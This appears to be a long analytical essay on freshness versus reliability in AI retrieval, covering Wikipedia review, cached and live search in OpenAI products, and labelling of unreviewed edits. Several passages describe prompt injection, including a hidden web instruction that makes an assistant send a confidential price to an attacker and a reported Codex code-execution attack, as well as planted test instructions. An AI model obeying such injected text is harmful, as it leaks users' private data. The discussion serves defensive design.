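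The calculation helps explain why developers can wait for days but a news assistant can't. Last week's version of a program usually still works, so being out of date does little harm. Still, in *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) objects that waiting also delays bug fixes and security patches, and doubts that it is very effective. Dependabot exempts security updates from the wait to avoid this delay.

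Exemptions from the wait create their own risk. A commenter on Brockmeier's article pointed out that if a maintainer can trigger an immediate upgrade, a malicious maintainer can too. According to Nesbitt, Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait when the version already in use has been withdrawn or has a known security problem, so a publisher can't skip the wait just by calling a new version urgent. An AI system could similarly stop using a passage once editors had reverted it, without trusting new edits labeled as corrections.

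The software also has to measure age from the right moment. Nesbitt describes a case in which Dependabot counted from when the code was written instead of when it was released. Code written 100 days ago and released yesterday would pass a seven-day wait immediately. Web pages can have the same problem, since their owners can put any date on them. The wait should start when the system, or a trusted archive, first retrieved the text from the public web.

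### Someone has to read first

If everyone waits for others to find faults, nobody may be left to find them. Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that developers who wait rely on less careful people to install malicious versions and suffer the consequences. He proposes that the registry instead hold every new version for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it. Debian, a Linux distribution, already makes new packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version.

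Woodruff replied that people who wait depend mainly on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. He also thought it unrealistic that everyone would wait. The Python attacks partly support both sides. Users sent 13 reports about litellm, while reports from people the registry trusted triggered telnyx's automatic removal. In both cases, the first report came more than an hour after the upload, so some people had to encounter the malicious version before anyone could warn the rest.

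While an AI system waits to use new Wikipedia edits, human readers and volunteers still see them, at least on pages that show new edits by default. But a short wait may not help on pages with few readers. If a page gets three views a day at random times, there is a 12% chance that anybody opens it in a given hour, and that person may not notice a falsehood or know how to fix it. Volunteers who watch the list of recent edits could still catch it.

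AI systems could also make bad edits last longer by drawing readers away from the pages. Suppose a page's long-lived bad edits last 30 days on average, and each visitor has the same small chance of fixing them. If half the visitors ask an AI system instead, those edits will last an average of 60 days, and the 3% exposure in the worked example will become 6%. A policy based on earlier revert times would then underestimate the risk to everyone who reads the page, whether directly or through the AI system.

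One remedy would be to count human page views, or later edits by other people, as well as hours. For example, a change might qualify after 500 views on a busy page and 20 on a quiet one, with a minimum time for both. The replay test could compare these thresholds with a fixed wait. Automated visits should not count, because a crawler can copy a false sentence without checking it.

Paterson applies his argument to text that AI systems read. He is building Soapstones, a shared collection of notes in which AI agents record how to do tasks, and he expects people to plant malicious instructions in such files. He proposes to hold every upload until a moderator has checked it for attacks and the agent's owner has confirmed it contains no secrets, such as passwords. This is closer to Wikipedia's review queue than to a waiting period, because a note that nobody checks stays unpublished however old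 it gets.

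## Cached and live search in current AI products

Companies can buy cached search instead of building their own store of older pages. OpenAI offers it in several products. Its documents explain the settings in some detail but don't mention a waiting period before changes to a page are included, or anyone approving the text. Cached search is partly meant to stop private data from leaving the system, which has little to do with whether a page is accurate.

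### Codex and OpenAI's developer tools

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes and runs code on a developer's computer and can look up documentation as it works. OpenAI's *Config basics*, as of 3 June 2026, lists three search settings: "cached", "live" and "disabled". Cached is the default for tasks on the developer's own computer, and its results come from an index that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection from arbitrary live pages, but still tells developers to treat the results as untrusted.

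If the developer gives Codex full access to the computer, the default changes to live search. This is a poor default for security, because an injection can do the most damage when the agent has the fewest limits. A company can set the search mode explicitly, or forbid full access on the machines it manages. Setting cached search in each employee's personal configuration isn't enough, because a project's configuration file overrides it once the employee marks the project as trusted.

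Vaughan's *Indexed Web Search* cites a May 2026 disclosure by the security company Cymulate that a crafted web page could make the coding agent Codex run an attacker's code on Windows. The attack combined a prompt injection with a trick that replaced a program Codex would normally run.

Cached search can also give programmers outdated information. Firecrawl describes asking Codex for the latest list of changes to a software library. Codex searched and gave detailed upgrade instructions, but they were wrong because the library had changed substantially three weeks earlier. The answer had no date or warning. Firecrawl sells a competing tool, so it has a commercial reason to publicise a bad case, and a single case can't show how common the problem is. If a developer's tools install the newest version of a library while the agent reads documentation for the previous one, the agent may write code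 that doesn't run. A waiting period for new packages would make this mismatch less likely, because the installed version would also be older.

OpenAI's tools for other companies have the opposite default. OpenAI's *Web search* page covers the Responses API, which other companies' programs use to send requests to OpenAI's models. Another page with the same title covers the Agents API, a similar interface for agents, and includes a test from September 2026.

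| Tool | Default search | How to get cached search |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with limited access | Cached | Leave the default |
| Codex with full access | Live | Choose "cached" explicitly |
| Responses API, current search tool | Live | Set "external_web_access" to false |
| Responses API, older preview tool | Live | Move to the current tool |
| Agents API | Live | Set the mode to "cached" |

The older preview tool ignores the "external_web_access" setting, so a company could set it to false and still get live search. OpenAI's search models for Chat Completions, an older interface, don't offer the setting. A designer should therefore test whether the system uses live search instead of relying on the configuration file.

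### The reported "indexed" mode

Vaughan also describes a fourth Codex setting, "indexed", which he says arrived in version 0.142.0 on 22 June 2026. In this setting, search queries go to the live web, but Codex can open only pages whose addresses OpenAI's servers have approved, and users can't add to the approved list. Vaughan is a third party who cites OpenAI's changelog and a proposed code change. *Config basics* predates the reported release, so a developer should confirm the setting in the current changelog.

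If the account is right, indexed mode would provide fresher search results than cached mode while keeping Codex away from most unknown pages. But Vaughan notes that the short extracts in search results can contain injections, and LiveNewsBench found that models often answer from such extracts without opening a page.

Approving an address also protects much less than approving a specific revision of the page. Suppose OpenAI's servers approve a documentation page that anyone can edit, and a stranger adds an instruction to it an hour later. The address is the same, so a system that fetches the page live could read the new instruction. Whether this would happen in Codex depends on whether indexed mode opens the live page or a stored copy, and on how often the servers recheck approved pages.

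### Offline web search in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has a cached search option called offline web search. According to OpenAI's help page *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, last updated in July 2026, it is available to some business, education, healthcare and government customers. Some regulated workspaces have it on by default. ChatGPT may not show a label when the option is on, so an employee might not know that it is reading stored pages.

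OpenAI says it may update some content quickly but does not guarantee a refresh time for any page. How often it refreshes a page depends partly on the site's popularity and on whether the site allows OpenAI's crawler. A designer therefore can't use a single number of days in the staleness formula. The stored copy of a national newspaper's front page may be minutes old while the copy of a town council's notice is months old, and both could appear in the same answer.

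Some pages are missing altogether. New pages, rarely visited pages and pages deep inside a site are harder for the crawler to find or less likely to be in the index. Pages that require a login or load their content through scripts may also be missing or incomplete. These gaps particularly affect breaking news and local information, where the first source is often a new page. If a page is missing, ChatGPT may respond that it can't open the address, so the user at least knows that something is missing.

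An old copy can cause more harm because the user may not realise it is old. OpenAI says results may not include the time it stored the page, so the system can't always follow the earlier advice to give the date of the text it read. If ChatGPT reads a copy of a regulator's recall list that was stored before a recall and has no capture time, the user can't tell that the list is out of date.

OpenAI recommends offline search for research on stable subjects. It advises against using it in these cases:

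- The user needs the latest information. OpenAI recommends live search if the workspace permits it, or giving ChatGPT the current source directly.
- The user needs to prove what a page said at a particular time. An official document or a dated archive is better evidence.
- The answer depends on one particular address. The user may have to upload the document or paste its text.
- The subject appears mainly on small or specialised sites. The user should compare other sources, since the stored pages may be missing or old.

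Pasting text from a live page into ChatGPT gives it current information, but can bring back the security problem because any hidden instructions in the copied text come with it. Employees at least choose which pages to copy, but they rarely read every line of a long document first.

### What Lockdown Mode protects

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive information. OpenAI announced it for enterprise, education and healthcare plans on 13 February 2026, and began extending it to personal accounts and to businesses that sign up without a sales contract on 4 June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing in this mode uses only cached content, so no live web request leaves OpenAI's network.

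Suppose a user uploads a confidential contract and asks ChatGPT to compare its terms with published prices. One of the web pages it reads contains a hidden instruction to copy the contract's price into a web address on the attacker's site and open that address. Live browsing would then send the price to the attacker's server. With cached browsing, ChatGPT may still follow the instruction, but it looks for the address in OpenAI's store, so nothing reaches the attacker.

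Images can leak data in the same way, because displaying an image from the web means requesting its address. Lockdown Mode therefore limits images too, along with file downloads and network access for code that ChatGPT generates. It also turns off Deep Research, which writes long reports from many sources, and agent mode, which can act on websites. Losing these features may matter more to some users than having to read older pages.

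Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, explains the protection using what he calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can steal data when an AI system has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Lockdown Mode removes the third condition. Willison, who writes about AI security, likes that fixed rules enforce the limit, since an attacker could fool an AI model that judged each request. He also infers that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

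Reviewed revisions reduce a different part of the risk, the untrusted content. A designer could use both. Review would keep some hidden instructions out of the text, and cached browsing would make it harder for the rest to cause a data leak. If the system handles no private data and can't take actions, blocking its outgoing requests prevents much less harm, though a false page can still mislead the user.

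In principle, cached browsing can protect private data without relying on old pages. Serving a one-minute-old copy avoids a request to the attacker's server just as well as serving a month-old one. The loss of freshness comes from the limits of the store, and OpenAI could refresh the store more often without weakening this protection, as long as the user's chat doesn't determine which addresses the crawler visits. If it did, an injection could make the crawler send private data to the attacker.

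A company that builds its own system can sometimes protect private data without giving up live search. OpenAI advises developers to search the public web and look up private records in separate requests. The request that reads untrusted pages then has no private records to leak. But if the program passes the web results into the second request, they could carry a hidden instruction, so the second request shouldn't be able to contact outside servers.

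According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an injection can still appear in cached web content or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off connected apps, and an app that can write to a place an attacker can see can also leak data. Lockdown Mode doesn't change network access in Codex either, so companies have to configure that coding agent separately.

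### Cached text is not checked text

Some descriptions of cached search suggest that someone has cleaned the pages. Vaughan writes that OpenAI has "crawled and sanitised" the content before Codex reads it, and a table in the same article calls the content "pre-screened". Vaughan's earlier article, *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration* (2026), is closer to OpenAI's own description and says that the results come from an index that OpenAI maintains. Maintaining an index can mean only storing and updating pages. OpenAI may run automatic checks on them, but its documents on Codex and offline search don't describe any. On its offline search page, OpenAI warns that stored content can contain malicious instructions.

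OpenAI's more modest statement that caching reduces exposure could still be right. A live system could read an attacker's new web page immediately, but a cached system can't read it until the crawler has stored it, which may never happen if nobody visits the page. Caching helps mainly by leaving out unknown pages. As the earlier calculation showed, a stored copy is no cleaner on average than the live page was when the crawler visited.

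A designer should therefore trust cached text only as much as unreviewed text. The designer would have to match a stored Wikipedia article to its page history to tell whether it came from a reviewed revision, which is harder without a capture time.

### Services built from a dated dump

Some knowledge services use a *dump*, a download of an entire site or database as it stood at one time. The service can index the text and answer questions from it without contacting the original site. Freshness is much easier to measure for a dump than for a web cache because everything in a dump has the same known date.

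Suppose a service replaces its dump every 30 days and starts using each one immediately. Averaged over the month, a fact that changes once in 100 days on average will be out of date in the dump about 14% of the time, and one that changes once a year about 4% of the time. These estimates again assume that changes happen at random, and that the service keeps to its schedule. A designer should therefore ask for the date of the current dump as well as the planned schedule.

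A designer can't tell from a dump's date whether anyone checked its contents. Like any snapshot, a dump can contain vandalism unless the service first selects trustworthy revisions, as the makers of the 2011 offline Wikipedia collection did.

### Measuring a product's freshness and resistance to attack

OpenAI's documents on these settings don't give the typical age of a cached result or the share of injections that succeed in each mode. A customer who needs those figures has to ask for them or run a test.

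A designer using OpenAI's Responses API can test freshness by sending the same questions with live access on and off. The designer should require the model to search, since it may otherwise answer from memory. OpenAI provides a list of the addresses the model consulted, so the designer can see whether the two runs used the same pages. The list can also include live sports, weather and financial feeds. The designer should check these separately, because a current football score from a feed doesn't show that the stored web pages are current.

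Wikipedia's edit history can help date the copies. If the model quotes a sentence that an editor added on 3 March but not its replacement from 10 March, the copy was probably made between those dates. Repeating this test for a few hundred edits would give a range of ages. The sample also needs smaller sites with dated changes, because OpenAI may refresh a site as popular as Wikipedia unusually often.

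To test injections, the company could choose one of its own pages that is already in the store and add an instruction for AI assistants to include a made-up word in their answers. The company could then count how often the word appears with live and cached search, and how long it keeps appearing in cached answers after it removes the instruction. Other people's assistants might read the page too, so the instruction must do nothing except add the word. This test would show what happens once planted text is on a page. Finding out how easily an attacker could get a new page into the store would require a separate test with new pages.

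### Four questions for a vendor

The same questions apply to search from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity or any other vendor: what it stores, who has checked the text, whether users can see how old the text is and how they can get a newer version. The table compares the OpenAI settings with a dump and with reviewed Wikipedia text, using Vaughan's description of the indexed mode.

| Text the system reads | What is stored | Who checked it | Is its age shown? | How to get newer text |
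|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, cached | Web results in OpenAI's index | OpenAI describes no review | Not in Firecrawl's example | Switch to live search |
| Codex, indexed | A list of approved addresses; queries are live | OpenAI's servers approve addresses, which is weaker than approving text | Unclear | Switch to live search |
| ChatGPT offline search | Indexed and cached web pages | OpenAI describes no review and warns of malicious instructions | Not always | Upload or paste the source, or use live search if permitted |
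| ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode | Cached web pages | OpenAI warns that injections may remain | Not guaranteed | Upload the source, or turn the mode off for one chat on a personal account |
| A dump | Everything in the download, as of one date | Nobody, unless the service selects revisions | Yes, if the service gives the dump's date | Wait for the next dump or use another source |
| Reviewed Wikipedia revision | Each saved revision, with its time and author | A trusted editor, or software relying on the author's record or automatic rules | Yes, in the page history | Request the newest revision |

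## Combining reviewed and unreviewed text, and labelling the difference

An AI system with access to both the last reviewed revision of a page and the newest one can switch to the newest when a question seems urgent, or give the model both and mark the unreviewed changes. These combinations can recover some of the lost freshness, but each fails in a different way, and some work only if the model or the user pays attention to a label.

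An invented example shows the differences. German Wikipedia has a reviewed biography of a retired minister, Anna Berg. At noon on Tuesday, someone without an account changes "is" to "was" and gives that day as her date of death. Two news organisations report the death at 13:00, and a reviewer approves the edit at 18:00. At 12:10, at 13:30 and at noon on Wednesday, a user asks an assistant whether Berg is still alive. The assistant can search news sites as well as Wikipedia.

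### Switching to the newest text for urgent questions

The simplest combination is to retrieve reviewed text by default and the newest text only for time-sensitive questions. Before retrieval, the software estimates whether the answer may have changed recently and, if so, requests the newest revision of each page. The model receives only one version of each page either way, so nobody has to design a label.

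The outcome then depends on the test for urgency. At 12:10, no news site has mentioned Berg, and a single edit to her page is not unusual. A test that looks at wording might flag a question containing "still alive", but it probably wouldn't flag "How old is Anna Berg?", even though her death changes that answer too. The assistant would give her age as if she were living, and the user would have no reason to doubt it.

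To find these misses, a designer can sample questions that the system answered from reviewed text and check a few days later whether the newest text at the time had a better answer. To find harmful false alarms, the designer can look for answers based on unreviewed text that volunteers later reverted.

### Marking the unreviewed changes

The system can instead read the reviewed article for every question and add any pending changes as a separate passage:

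1. Fetch the latest reviewed revision and the newest one, and compare them.
2. Copy each changed sentence in both its old and new forms, since "was" on its own tells the model very little. Include deletions, because a newcomer may have corrected a falsehood by removing it.
3. Put these sentences in their own passage, with the time of each edit and a note that nobody has approved it.
4. Tell the model to answer from the reviewed text, and to mention a pending change only if it affects the answer and only as unconfirmed.
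5. Check the finished answer. If it includes a claim that appears only in the marked passage, make sure the warning is there too.

The model may still blend the two passages and state the pending claim as a fact. A designer can measure how often this happens by sampling answers that used the marked passage and counting those that omit the warning.

Even when the labels work, this policy can spread rumours. During the 42 minutes the Altman hoax was on Wikipedia, the system could have told everyone who asked about him that an unreviewed edit reported his death. That is better than announcing the death as fact, but it could still frighten a relative or give a journalist a false lead. For a death or a criminal accusation, a designer may prefer to leave the claim out until someone else confirms it.

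### Requiring independent sources to agree

Under this policy, the assistant can use an unreviewed claim only after other sources support it. The software turns the edit into a checkable claim, such as "Anna Berg died on Tuesday", and searches for reports. It groups reports that come from the same original source and counts the groups. If the policy requires two groups, the assistant can use the claim about Berg soon after 13:00, provided the two news organisations got their information separately.

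It is hard to tell whether two sources reached a claim independently. Suppose each has a 5% chance of repeating a particular false claim. If they are independent, both will repeat it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But if the second source copies the first in one case out of five, the figure rises to 0.05 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 1.2%, nearly five times as much.

A system that counted Google's Knowledge Panel as a second source could have treated the Altman hoax as confirmed. Any report published after a Wikipedia edit may have copied the edit. A stricter rule would count only reports that cite another source, such as the family or a hospital.

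World Monitor, a small news-tracking project, acknowledges in its documentation that it has no separate test of whether the outlets that appear to corroborate a story are independent. It does cap a story's credibility score if five Russian state news desks run the same headline.

Requiring agreement also delays true news that few people cover. If only one local paper reports a village councillor's death, the claim may never be accepted. A designer should record how long true claims take to be accepted after they are first published, and how many never are. Someone also has to trace a sample of accepted claims back to their origins by hand to find false agreement.

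### Letting unreviewed text inform answers but not actions

Suppose the assistant also manages a conference where Berg was due to speak. Under this policy, it may tell the organiser about the reported death, but it may not cancel her hotel booking or email the other speakers based on an unreviewed edit.

Software outside the model has to enforce the limit. It tracks the passages that enter the conversation, and once an unreviewed one does, it blocks any tool that sends data, spends money, deletes files or runs code. The user can approve individual actions. Opening a web address counts as sending data, as in the Lockdown Mode example. Because the model cannot lift the block, a hidden instruction that changes the model's output still can't trigger a blocked action without the user's approval.

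This can fail when the assistant saves its own notes. If it saves "Berg has died" to its memory at 12:10, it may read the note a week later with no sign that the claim came from an unreviewed edit. The software therefore has to attach the mark to anything the model writes while unreviewed text is in its input. A designer can test this by putting a harmless instruction in a private copy of a page and checking whether the assistant later acts on it.

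Blocking too many actions can also cause trouble, because most of the web is unreviewed and users may have to approve actions so often that they stop reading the requests. Very fast approvals in the logs would be a warning sign of this. But exempting reviewed text from the block would be risky, because reviewers may miss a hidden instruction. If an assistant can do serious damage, it is safer to block actions after it reads any outside text, reviewed or not.

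This policy does nothing to make the answer more accurate. An organiser who believes a false report can still cancel the hotel herself.

### What the user is told about Anna Berg

The table assumes that the urgency test also checks for news reports, and that the action-blocking system marks unreviewed changes in its answers.

| Policy | At 10 minutes | At 90 minutes | After one day |
|---|---|---|---|
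| Switch for urgent questions | "Yes" if the test misses the question; "No, she died today" if it doesn't | "No, she died today." | "No, she died on Tuesday." |
| Mark unreviewed changes | "Her reviewed biography describes her as alive. An unreviewed edit made 10 minutes ago gives today as her date of death. I found no news report confirming it." | "Two news organisations report that she died today. Her reviewed biography doesn't include this yet." | "No, she died on Tuesday." |
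| Require agreement | "Her biography, last reviewed on Sunday, describes her as alive." | "No. Two news organisations report that she died today." | "No, she died on Tuesday." |
| Block actions | The same answer as with marked changes, but the assistant won't cancel her hotel | The news reports, and a request for permission before cancelling | "No, she died on Tuesday." The assistant may cancel if the designer allows actions based on reviewed text |

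After a day, all four systems give the same answer, so the choice matters mainly in the first few hours. If the noon edit had been a hoax, the switching system could have reported a false death at 12:10, the systems that mark changes would have reported it with a warning, and the system that requires agreement would have been right. Because the edit is true, the system that requires agreement is wrong at 12:10, although it gives the date of the last review.

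A system could combine these policies by requiring two news organisations to confirm claims about deaths and crimes, marking other pending changes, and blocking actions in both cases. The assistant could then mention a pending change to a footballer's goal count without waiting for confirmation, since an error there would do little harm.

### Do models pay attention to labels?

Putting a date on every passage wasn't enough to prevent outdated text from causing harmful answers in the *HoH* experiment. Adding one outdated passage still more than tripled the share of harmful answers. The experiment doesn't show how much the dates helped, because every model had them.

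A label more explicit than a date may work better. Ahmed and colleagues had much more success with the largest models by telling them when old guidance had stopped applying than by changing the date of the question. Given only a date, a model has to infer whether the fact has changed. While an edit is pending, though, a system can only tell the model how to handle the uncertainty.

Both experiments used genuine text of different ages. Neither tested a note such as "nobody has reviewed this change", a rating of the source's reliability, or a warning not to follow instructions in an "untrusted" passage. A designer who relies on such notes should test them on the model that will use them.

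One way to test a label is to collect about 300 old edits that were pending when someone asked a relevant question, including some that reviewers later approved and some that they reverted. The model answers each question three times: with no label, with "pending edit" and the date, and with "Nobody has checked this change. Mention it only as unconfirmed." The designer then counts how often the answer states the claim as fact, gives it with a warning or leaves it out. If a label makes the model leave out every pending change, the answers will be as out of date as if the model had retrieved only reviewed text.

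If the true rates under two labels were 20% and 30%, an experiment with separate samples would need about 290 questions per label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing the same edits under every label usually requires fewer questions. The designer should test hidden instructions separately, because a model that correctly describes a claim as unconfirmed might still follow an instruction next to it.

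### Do readers notice?

In June 2021, Google Search began showing a notice about fast-changing results, at first in English in the United States. Google says its systems detect when a topic is changing rapidly and a range of sources has not yet covered it. The notice begins, "It looks like these results are changing quickly," followed by an explanation that reliable sources may need time to add information. Google's example was a search for a UFO filmed travelling at 106 miles an hour.

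Android Police's *Google Search will warn you when a topic is so fresh* (2021) points out that the notice doesn't change the results. A false report can therefore still be the first link below the warning. Google's announcement suggests checking back later but includes no figures on how many users do.

Some notices are too vague to help. Google sometimes shows "An AI Overview is not available for this search" instead of an AI-written summary. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) reports that this happened most often in searches about political figures and sensitive political topics. A user who sees the message after searching for "Anna Berg dead" can't tell whether Google lacked reliable sources, had a technical fault or chose not to answer, and so can't tell from it whether the story is uncertain.

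The same article cites research suggesting that people are much less likely to click on news links when an AI summary appears prominently above them. So a label that only advises people to check the sources probably won't protect many of them. It would be better to state in the answer itself that the claim comes from a recent, unreviewed edit, as in "According to an unreviewed edit made 10 minutes ago, she died today."

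None of this measures whether people understand review labels. A company could test that by randomly showing users one of several versions of an answer, then asking whether Berg is dead and how sure they are. A version without the claim would show what users already believed. Counting clicks on the label would be less useful, since someone can understand a warning without clicking on it.

### Where labels get lost

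Wikipedia's editors often put a notice at the top of an article about a current event to warn that the information may change quickly. An AI system can lose this notice before its model reads the article. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, supplies data feeds to companies that reuse Wikipedia. Its *API Data Dictionary* describes an experimental format that splits articles into sections and leaves HTML tables and superscripts out of the plain text. English Wikipedia usually builds its current-event notices as tables and its "citation needed" marks as superscripts, so the plain text would probably omit both.

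Some of the information is still available elsewhere in the feed. A list of the article's templates can show that it has a current-event notice. Another field counts the article's "citation needed" marks, but the model can't tell from the count which sentences lack a source.

A retriever can also separate a warning from the text it applies to. If the warning is at the top of a long article and the retriever returns a paragraph from the middle, the model gets the paragraph without the warning. The same thing happens when a search result shows a short extract. The software should therefore copy the review status onto every passage before it divides the page.

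Labels can disappear again when the model combines passages. The ADM+S Centre study found that Google's AI summaries of political issues often lacked prominent source links beside the text, and warned that blending several sources into one account can obscure where a claim came from. WashU (2026) describes an audit that compared 98,020 claims from Google's summaries with the cited pages and found that about 11% were unsupported or contradicted by those pages. The audit did not measure how often summaries dropped warnings, but a summary could easily turn "an unconfirmed report that Berg has died" into "Berg has died".

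The assistant may also drop the warning when it answers a later question. If the user asks, "When is the funeral?", it may answer as though the death were confirmed. It may also leave the warning out of a one-line summary that the user wants to send to colleagues.

To prevent this, the software can add the label instead of the model. The model returns each claim with the number of the passage it came from. The software looks up whether that passage is reviewed and adds fixed wording if it isn't. This fails if the model gives the wrong passage number, so the software also has to check that the passage supports the claim. It should store the passage's review status with the conversation and add the label again when a later answer repeats the claim.

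### Google's changing policy on AI answers to breaking news

Google applies its own version of an urgency test, but when a search concerns breaking news, it sometimes withholds its AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the search results, rather than switching to a different revision. In *AI Overviews*, a 2024 post about early mistakes in the feature, Google said it aimed not to show these summaries for hard news, where freshness and accuracy are important. In March 2025, it made a weaker commitment in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, saying only that they "may not appear" for current events or breaking stories.

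Two months later, Google's vice president of news partnerships, Jaffer Zaidi, again told a conference that the company purposefully did not trigger AI Overviews for hard news, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories*. Measurements from the following year suggest that Google usually withheld them from breaking news, though not always. The shares vary greatly with the choice of searches:

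| Searches | When | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Trending US news, from NewzDash (2025) | 2025 | 3.47% |
| Political and news searches in Australia, from the ADM+S Centre | April–June 2025 | Nearly half |
| Breaking news and major headlines, from Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) | March 2026 | 5.38% |
| Political searches on trending topics, from WashU | March–April 2026 | 7.5% |

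NewzDash, which sells search-tracking tools to publishers, also supplied the March 2026 figure for breaking news. The Australian searches don't show that Google summarised half of all breaking news, because they included long-running political issues, on which a summary is less likely to go out of date within hours.

WashU reports that nearly 65% of searches phrased as questions produced an AI Overview, compared with 9.5% of other searches. Someone who types "Is Anna Berg still alive?" may therefore be much more likely to get an AI answer than someone who types only her name. The difference isn't specific to news, but a company that tested its urgency rule only with keywords could miss the problem.

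In May 2026, Google announced that its AI summaries for some questions about developing topics would include a prominent row of recent articles. A spokesperson later confirmed to Search Engine Land that the feature was live for mobile users in the United States. Tobitt (2026), in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries*, interprets the change as a sign that Google increasingly summarises breaking news.

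She reports NewzDash's analysis of the 30 days to 28 July. Among searches on trending news topics that showed a "Top Stories" row, 15.5% had it inside an AI Overview. So at least 15.5% of these searches had an AI summary, and more may have had one with the news row outside it. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 3.47% from 2025, but it suggests that AI summaries of news have become more common.

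Including recent headlines in the summary helps readers see that a story is still developing. It doesn't show which article each sentence came from or whether anyone has confirmed it, so readers still have to compare the summary with the articles.

### Signals that a designer can use

Wikimedia Enterprise supplies several signals that could help a system decide when to use a new revision. One field, *is_flagged_stable*, records whether the community has approved the revision. According to the service, "true" is usually a good sign, but "false" does not mean the revision is vandalism.

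The feed leaves this field out when it is false or doesn't apply, so a missing field may mean that the revision is waiting for review or that the wiki doesn't use Flagged Revisions. The designer therefore needs a separate list of the wikis and pages that have review, and should also check whether the feed sends an update when a reviewer approves a revision hours after somebody saved it.

The feed also marks new English articles that search engines shouldn't index. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* explains that articles less than 90 days old stay unindexed until a volunteer has patrolled them. The mark gives a designer some evidence of whether a new page has been checked, even though English Wikipedia has few reviewed revisions. Articles become indexable automatically after 90 days, so a page without the mark may not have been checked.

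Another field, *is_breaking_news*, is the closest to a ready-made test of urgency. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Breaking News {Content Integrity}*, it looks for spikes in editing, and its first version was to cover only new articles. Filters proposed for the prototype in a Wikimedia Phabricator task would require an article to have at least five edits, be less than 24 hours old and have some other sign of news, such as a current-event notice.

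Anna Berg's biography would be too old to qualify, and one edit wouldn't be enough anyway. Wikimedia Enterprise doesn't mention these limits in its description of the field, so the field may now cover older articles. A designer can find out by checking whether the field changed after a few dozen recent deaths, and how long it took.

The prototype was to keep its flag on for 24 hours after detecting a spike, because recognising the end of a spike is a separate problem, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigation*. A fixed period is easy to apply, but it can end while officials are still revising an earthquake's death toll, or continue for most of a day after an election result is final.

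The feed's *revert risk* score estimates how likely volunteers are to undo an edit. Wikimedia Enterprise suggests that customers use it to decide whether to take the latest edit or wait for the next revision. Under the marking policy, the system could leave out pending changes with high scores. But *What are Credibility Signals* warns that the signals are not judgements about accuracy, and a true report of a death may score high simply because a newcomer wrote it.

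A single cut-off would work very differently across languages. In May 2025, developers chose a cut-off for each edition that would flag about 15% of unreverted edits, as described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run analysis to retrieve thresholds for high impact wikis*. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Edition | Cut-off | Reverted edits that the score missed |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 0.42 | 4% |
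| Turkish | 0.61 | 15% |
| Welsh | 0.11 | 48% |
| Malayalam | 0.94 | 50% |
| Hausa | 0.48 | 68% |

On Hausa Wikipedia, the score would flag 614 edits that someone reverted, along with 19,264 that nobody did. That might be acceptable for a filter that helps volunteers choose what to check. If an AI system used the score to withhold text, most of the withheld edits would be ones that volunteers had left in place.

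### Setting the urgency test

A designer can set the urgency test the same way, by choosing how many errors of one kind are acceptable and measuring how many of the other kind result. If the test misses a real change, the user gets a stale answer. A false alarm lets in unreviewed text, which does no harm if the text is correct. If the newest and reviewed revisions are identical, the system can skip the test.

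For questions where they differ, let p be the chance that only the newest text gives the right answer, and q the chance that it contains a bad edit that would spoil an answer the reviewed text would have got right. If a stale answer costs C and a poisoned one costs P, the newest text is the better choice when

p × C > q × P.

Suppose the two versions differ for 3,000 of 100,000 questions. As in the earlier labelling example, only the newest text gives the right answer for 15% of them (450). Suppose also that the newest text would spoil the answer for another 2% (60). Without further information, the newest text is better if a poisoned answer is less than 7.5 times as bad as a stale one.

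A useful test separates the 450 from the 60. This is difficult because a hoax about a death looks as urgent as a true report, so a test that reacts to dramatic news will catch both. The table compares three invented tests. The last two columns give the harm each test prevents minus the harm it causes, where one unit is the harm from one stale answer.

| Test | Stale answers prevented | Poisoned answers caused | Net benefit if a poisoned answer is 5 times as bad | If it is 20 times as bad |
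|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 270 | 6 | 240 | 150 |
| Medium | 405 | 30 | 255 | −195 |
| Loose | 441 | 54 | 171 | −639 |

If a poisoned answer is five times as bad as a stale one, the medium test is slightly better than the strict one. If it is 20 times as bad, only the strict test does more good than harm. The loose test is worse than the medium one in both cases, because it prevents 36 more stale answers but causes 24 more poisoned ones.

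The designer can get the real counts by running several versions of the test on old questions with labelled answers. Each version should use only signals that existed when the user asked. The questions should include deaths of obscure people and hoaxes about famous ones, because ordinary traffic may contain too few of either. An attacker can trigger the test deliberately, so error rates on past questions may understate the number of poisoned answers.

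Different subjects may need different settings. A false football score is little more annoying than a stale one, so the test can be fairly loose. For a medicine recall, both errors are dangerous and changing the setting would only trade one for the other, so the earlier advice to send the user to the regulator's list applies whichever version the assistant reads.

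## How attackers use recent text, and how they use delay

An attacker who knows that a system reads the newest text can plant a falsehood just before many people ask about its subject. If the system uses only reviewed text instead, an attacker can earn automatic approval, slow the reviewers down, or profit from an error while its correction awaits review.

### Pages planted before reliable ones exist

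A search in the first hour of an event may find few reliable pages, so a planted page has little competition. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd call a search that returns few or no results a *data void*. Most voids are harmless because hardly anyone makes the search. An attacker can use one when breaking news, or an unfamiliar phrase in a news report, sends many people looking for the same words. Voids caused by breaking news eventually fill up, according to Nieman Lab (2019), so the attacker has to act quickly.

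Attackers can also create a void by inventing an event. If a website claims that an official insulted voters at a village meeting, no reliable page will contradict it at first, because no journalist has heard of the meeting.

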